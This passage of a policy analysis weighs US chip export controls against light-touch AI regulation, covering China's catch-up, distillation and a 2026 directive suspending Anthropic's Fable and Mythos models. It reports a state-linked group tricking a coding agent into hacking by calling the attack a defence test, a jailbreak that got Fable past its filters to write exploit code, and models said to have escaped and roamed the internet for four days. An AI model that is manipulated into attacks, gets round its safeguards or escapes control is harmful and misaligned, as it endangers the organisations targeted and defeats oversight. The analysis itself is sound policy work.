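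Epoch AI's data allow a rough check using the simple estimate of delay, which assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, by an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about one-eleventh as much. By the simple estimate, a developer with that much compute should have needed about 16 months to match GPT-5. Moonshot's next model, K2.6, passed GPT-5's score in a little over eight months. However, Epoch AI has no compute estimate for K2.6, which may have used more than K2.5, and the scores of K2.6 and GPT-5 are close enough that their order could be wrong. CAISI also found V4 level with GPT-5 after eight months.

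Chinese developers therefore seem to have caught up about twice as fast as their compute would predict. Faster algorithmic progress could explain this if the rate were about thirtyfold a year instead of sixfold, which is within the very wide range that Ho and colleagues allow. Otherwise the developers had help from something else, such as distillation or seeing which methods had already worked for others. The controls may still have slowed them, since they might have caught up even sooner with more chips, but the lag in months is a poor measure of how much the chip shortage hurts them.

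### Money, researchers and copying

American companies have far more money than Chinese ones. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, though the comparison leaves out Chinese government funds. CAISI puts Z.ai's revenue that year at $105 million. All of that would buy about 5,000 chips at $20,000 each. Z.ai would have struggled to build an American-sized cluster out of its own income even if it could have bought the chips legally.

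A lack of money is becoming a weaker explanation for the gap, though. By July 2026 investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion, up from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January, so it could presumably raise enough to pay for a large cluster. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

American laboratories also have more researchers and pay them better. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Qian says they are hard to lure back partly because Chinese laboratories are short of compute, which leaves researchers less free to try new ideas.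 The controls may therefore be causing part of the talent gap, so the gap can't be treated as a completely separate explanation for why Chinese models trail.

Access to data is a cause that depends less on export controls. Post-training, which refines a model after its basic training, needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is much less developed. Qian cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic used about 5% of their combined compute for post-training in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Distillation is valuable to Chinese developers partly because an American model's answers can supply the data they lack.

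Scaling01 noticed that since about autumn 2025 Chinese developers' scores on Artificial Analysis's index had been rising faster than American developers' scores, even though the Chinese developers had less compute. Distillation could explain this, as could training for well-known public tests or the fact that catching up is easier than leading. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on how Chinese laboratories keep pace, gives a simpler explanation, which is that Z.ai is very good at building models. All of these explanations could be true at once, and nobody has convincingly shown how much each one contributes.

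Chinese policy may also help explain the gap. Chan told Congress that Beijing aims to spread AI through industries such as manufacturing and health care, not to build artificial general intelligence. Even so, several Chinese laboratories are trying to reach the frontier.

### Did developers change what they did after the rules?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared Chinese and American software developers around major American policy announcements. They counted forks, which are copies that people make of open projects, for projects related to language models. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, and it was largest around export-control announcements. Chinese research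 also shifted towards methods that use less compute after the 2022 rules.

The comparison with American developers helps rule out a worldwide surge of interest in AI as the explanation, since that should have affected both groups. But ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and Beijing was already promoting open-source software, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Copying a project also doesn't measure how good anyone's best model is. The study is reasonable evidence that Chinese developers responded to the controls, but it doesn't show whether the controls slowed them down.

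### The evidence closest to the cause

The most direct evidence comes from models that were released late. A failed training run on Huawei's chips delayed a DeepSeek release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). This shows what happens when a good laboratory can't rely on Nvidia, but US export controls weren't the only cause. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology and were warning companies off Nvidia's H20 at the time.

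Chinese laboratories came under much more pressure in November 2026, when the United States restricted large rentals abroad. DeepSeek was reportedly already rationing its chatbot to save chips. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, calling the combination of the rule and American measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. His online post about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely before disappearing. Companies that build applications on existing models were much less worried, because few of them train their own.

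The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the companies who say Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. Moonshot expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because China doesn't have enough capacity to replace it. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also been looking to rent computing power in Europe.

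These sources are anonymous, and Chinese companies have some reason to blame Washington for delays or to press Beijing for help. But a laboratory that could do just as well with Chinese chips would have little reason to look for Nvidia chips in Europe.

Z.ai's delay is harder to attribute. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, the same month the rental rule took effect, and one source said that better American defences against distillation were partly responsible for holding it up. The rule could push the release into 2027, but the slippage up to November says more about distillation than about chips. Moonshot's source also said that the defences had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. (Moonshot has publicly denied that distillation explains K3's performance.)

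A wider gap in 2027 won't by itself show that chip controls work, because curbs on distillation and on rented chips are taking effect at the same time. Chan, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects blocking distillation to slow the updates between major releases, which depend on post-training. Chan expects the loss of rented chips to delay flagship models, which need long initial training runs.

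Comparing Chinese companies could also help. Paul Triolo, a consultant also quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If Moonshot's and Alibaba's flagship models are badly delayed in 2027 and DeepSeek's Huawei-trained V5 arrives on time, the rental rule would be the most likely reason. If all of them are delayed by about the same amount, the defences against distillation would be a more plausible cause.

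## The two tools compared on the same risks

The table covers five risks separately because a long delay to Kimi K4 would not stop a criminal from misusing an American model, and a safety framework written in San Francisco does not restrict the Chinese military. A mistake can mean missing a danger or blocking something harmless.

| Risk | Tool | Does it reach the risk? | How fast? | How does anyone check compliance? | What does a mistake cost? |
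|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a domestic model | Light-touch regulation | Yes | Before release, then days or weeks | Company tests and outside evaluators | Attackers find a gap, or honest users get refusals |
| | Export controls | Chip rules don't; an order covering a model reaches foreign users | Hours | The company must know each user's nationality | Every customer may lose the model |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | Light-touch regulation | Partly | Often after the event | Mostly the company's own monitoring | Harm spreads before outsiders know |
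| | Export controls | Not in American laboratories | Months or years for Chinese ones | Chip records | Foreign staff lose access to a model they need to fix |
| Military use by a rival state | Light-touch regulation | Only use of American models | Days, once the company notices | Company monitoring | Successful espionage |
| | Export controls | Yes, by limiting scale | Months or years | Sellers' records, customs data, investigations | Chips that nobody can recall, or sales lost to Huawei |
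| Dangerous open-weight models | Light-touch regulation | Only models from developers under the rules | Before release or never | Published tests | Permanent |
| | Export controls | Only before training | Months or years | Chip records | Permanent |
| Pressure to race | Light-touch regulation | If all the leading developers take part | As soon as they do | Audits | One careful company falls behind |
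| | Export controls | Between countries only | Months or years | Chip records | The rival tries harder to catch up |

Misuse is the risk developers can do most to reduce. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the group tricked the model by presenting the attack as a test of defences. The model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Chip controls were irrelevant because the spies used an American company's model. Anthropic caught them through its own monitoring, which is a success for voluntary safety, though nobody knows how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

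Loss of control is harder for both tools because it can happen before a release. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) says the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face breach roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A law that gives a company 15 days to report an incident can't stop one that lasts four days. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Lieu, a Democrat, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response. A power to shut models down would help only if somebody noticed the problem in time, so laboratories would also need better internal monitoring.

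Chip controls do more to limit how much AI a rival's military can run than to stop it from running AI at all. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored as 8-bit numbers, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, equal to the memory of 35 H100s. Running one copy would therefore take about five servers, which chip controls are unlikely to keep from a large country. The controls matter for running thousands of copies or training a better model, because both take far more chips.

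China's government has the most direct power over Chinese open-weight releases. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such restrictions could limit the spread of dangerous weights more than anything the US government has tried.

Holding China back also does little to reduce the competition among American companies. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of Moonshot. If chip controls increased Moonshot's lag to 12 months, Anthropic would still be only one month ahead of OpenAI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lead over the nearest rival determines how careful the leader can be without being overtaken. A rule that bound all the American developers would reduce the pressure to race much more directly.

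### The June 2026 directive

The two tools overlapped on 12 June 2026, ten days after the White House order that kept reviews of new models voluntary. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. It released Fable to the public with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

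Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, set off the dispute. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

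Accounts conflict on how much notice Anthropic received. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

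The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone who wasn't a US citizen or permanent resident, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The order would have allowed an American criminal to keep using them, which shows how poorly an export rule fits the danger of misuse.

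### The government's reasons and the disputed evidence

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. Officials also pointed to the jailbreak. Some reports said that a group linked to China might have gained access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press notes that this claim rested on a single source, and an Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said the White House had never raised it with the company.

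Officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of customers. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. Amazon's jailbreak bypassed Fable's filters, so distrust is a better explanation for why the letter also covered Mythos.

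The two sides described the jailbreak differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

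Anthropic's account is more convincing because it names models that others can test, while the government didn't publish its evidence. But Anthropic only showed that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. A government could reasonably want a way to stop a model quickly when that happens.

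Commerce let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and withdrew the directive on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks.

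Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have prevented the dispute.

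### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce relied on two powers. One lets it tell a company privately that the company needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but that using that concern to restrict every foreign person was unprecedented.

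The order also required an export. A company exports technology by sending it abroad or "releasing" it to a foreign person inside the United States. Giving a foreigner Fable's weights would probably qualify, but a customer only sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone doesn't count, and Mayer Brown cites three official opinions that using software remotely isn't an export.

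A chat with a model probably shouldn't count as an export just because a customer who asks enough questions can distil the model and so obtain the technology. Commerce could argue that it should, but the export rules already allow something similar. A company may give a foreign person in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without making a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could use it to reconstruct the original code.

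Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers a narrower theory, that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. This is more plausible, but it would only justify blocking those answers, and a Canadian could still use the model for harmless tasks such as summarising a contract. To defend the full ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't keep the dangerous answers from foreign users.

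No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to list its shares and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the listing. An order of doubtful legality can still be very effective against a company that can't risk months of uncertainty.

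### How a voluntary system produced a licence

The June order expressly did not authorise a compulsory licence for frontier models, yet Commerce imposed one on Anthropic ten days later. OpenAI was also affected. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government.

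Light-touch regulation had left officials with no ordinary way to stop a release, so they used a law written mainly for goods and technical secrets. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman expects the government to keep improvising like this until Congress provides a framework. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Commerce whether other models had the same abilities, what evidence it had, and what would get the restriction lifted. A good licensing law would settle the first and last of these questions before officials blocked anything.

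The directive took effect quickly, but the mistake did a lot of harm. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning, including organisations that were using them to defend their networks. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with GPS. The American military's ability to deny other countries the signal helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems, and a few more shutdowns could persuade countries to do the same with AI.

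The Washington Examiner opinion article *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026) reports that shares in Z.ai rose by as much as 48% when the company released GLM-5.2 soon after the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the release a response to the directive, but this can be true only of its marketing or timing, because nobody trains such a model in a day. They also note that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models. That growth began in late 2024, so the directive can't explain most of it.

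### Time helps only if someone uses it

Chip controls mostly postpone dangers, so their value for safety depends on how people use the extra time. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to 12 partners in April 2026, and later to about 40 more software companies, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. ChinaTalk reports that a co-founder of Z.ai said in June that China would have a comparable model by the end of the year. If so, defenders had about eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. In that case, a longer delay would help most if somebody also paid for more repairs.

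American rules don't oblige developers to use a lead over China to improve safety. A company can use the extra months to test its models more thoroughly or to keep racing its American rivals. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead doesn't apply while an American competitor is close, even if China is far behind. Export controls would therefore do more for safety if Congress combined them with a testing requirement for every leading American developer.

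Strong domestic rules and chip controls could also support each other. The rules would be easier to defend if the controls kept China well behind, and the controls would look less like an attempt to win at any cost if Americans accepted limits on their own developers.

### The race argument against regulation

Politicians often use competition with China as a reason to avoid domestic rules. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the race. Abiri doesn't dispute that national security matters, but argues that deregulation fails to provide it, and rejects all three assumptions on which the belief depends.

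The first is that moving faster creates a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread within months, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is the weakest part of Abiri's argument, because it relies on a percentage gap, and broader tests have put China four to eight months behind. A country that keeps releasing better models can stay ahead for years, even though each model's advantage disappears quickly.

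Abiri also denies that regulation necessarily slows innovation. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. But a review that Abiri cites found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This supports the claim that good rules do little harm to an industry's competitiveness, but it doesn't show that they speed the industry up.

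The remaining assumption is that winning the race makes a country safer. Abiri argues that dropping safeguards makes it easier to carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation now, to build biological weapons later, and eventually to deploy systems that nobody can control. This is the strongest point, because a pandemic started with an American model's help would kill Americans even if the United States were ahead. If every government removes safeguards because it fears the others will, they all end up in more danger.

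The best reply to Abiri is that American rules don't bind China. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, a developer Washington can't supervise may still build a dangerous model a little later. The United States would then face the same accident risk and a stronger military rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the related premise that AI could significantly amplify a state's power.

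This objection is strong against a long American pause but weak against an audit or a short review. Suppose every new model had to wait 30 days for government tests. The developer could train its next model during the wait, so customers would get each model a month late, but the delays wouldn't add up. With China at least four months behind, the United States would still be ahead. A licence with no deadline could reduce that lead far more, which is a good reason to set a deadline in the law.

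Supporters of chip controls should find a short review especially easy to accept. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that export controls are important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. The better the controls protect those advantages, the less a month of testing matters, so it's hard to argue that they are securing a comfortable lead and also that the United States can't spare the month.

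Graylin and Rosenwasser add that China already regulates AI. A public service there must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and more than 700 generative models had registered by the end of 2025. This shows that a fast-moving industry can survive compulsory reviews. Much of China's system deals with content, though, so the registrations aren't evidence that it tests for the dangers that concern American safety researchers. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a country in an all-out race wouldn't have discouraged its companies from buying H200s. But Beijing may expect a long race and want its own chip industry before it ends.

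### Who benefits from each approach

Nvidia gains from both loose export controls on chips and light regulation of the developers who buy them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts Nvidia chips at 67% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so almost anything that speeds up AI increases Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's warnings that export controls help Huawei could still be right, but they also support the policy that earns the company the most money.

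Anthropic favours strict chip controls and a government power to block dangerous models. The controls hurt Chinese competitors, and strict safety rules would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a company with a small safety team. Sacks has accused it of seeking "regulatory capture" through fear. The June directive complicates that accusation, because Anthropic was the first company to have a model blocked. Days earlier, Amodei had called for a power to block releases, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic therefore has an interest in a predictable power that applies equally to its rivals.

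Other American developers have used the race to argue for favourable policies. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House in 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A national effort to stay ahead can bring these companies government support and lighter rules. But after June they also have reason to want a law with clear criteria, because a voluntary system no longer guarantees that they can release a finished model.

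Chinese laboratories would benefit from more chips and from looser controls on renting them. They also gain customers when American models look unreliable, so a control on American models can help the companies that chip controls are meant to hold back. Huawei, by contrast, benefits from a ban on Nvidia's best chips because it protects Huawei's sales in China.

Safety campaigners disagree about how to combine regulation and export controls. Some helped build the chip controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces key work on the 2022 rules to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Critics, including in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, see those rules as part of an American race to artificial general intelligence, which many campaigners want to stop. The campaigner Andrea Miotti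 has proposed a treaty banning superintelligence. Campaigners gain influence when governments treat AI as dangerous, though most have no product to sell.

The administration also has an interest, because a vague power to switch off models gives officials leverage over companies they dislike. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that people should judge access restrictions by their effect on democratic accountability as well as on technical grounds. Published criteria would protect companies from arbitrary treatment and make a justified shutdown more credible.

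### Do controls help or hinder an agreement with China?

Chip controls could help by giving Washington something to trade for Chinese safety commitments, though Chatham House considers them weak leverage because China keeps finding ways around them. China wouldn't give up much for H200s, which it has discouraged its companies from buying. It might give up more for access to chipmaking machines or large overseas data centres, but those concessions would weaken the controls most.

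So far, export controls seem to have hindered talks on AI safety between the United States and China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, says that negotiations on AI focused on chips and compute for most of the past year. The two sides also mean different things by "AI safety". Chinese officials and companies mainly discuss existing problems such as content rules, model registration and the American chip restrictions. An American negotiator who wants to discuss the risk of losing control of AI may therefore have to discuss chips first.

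The controls also make a future agreement harder to verify. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would need to know roughly how many chips the other had. Smuggling and rentals through third countries make China's total very uncertain. Location checks on chips could reduce that uncertainty, but China would have little reason to accept them if the United States also used them to enforce a ban.

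Both governments may find it easier to start with their own models. The United States restricted Fable and Mythos because it feared foreign attackers, and Beijing is reportedly considering limits on overseas access to Chinese models for its own security reasons. Neither needs the other's permission to test a model for hacking ability before its weights are published. If each did so and shared the most serious findings, they could reduce a danger to both countries without first settling their dispute over chips.
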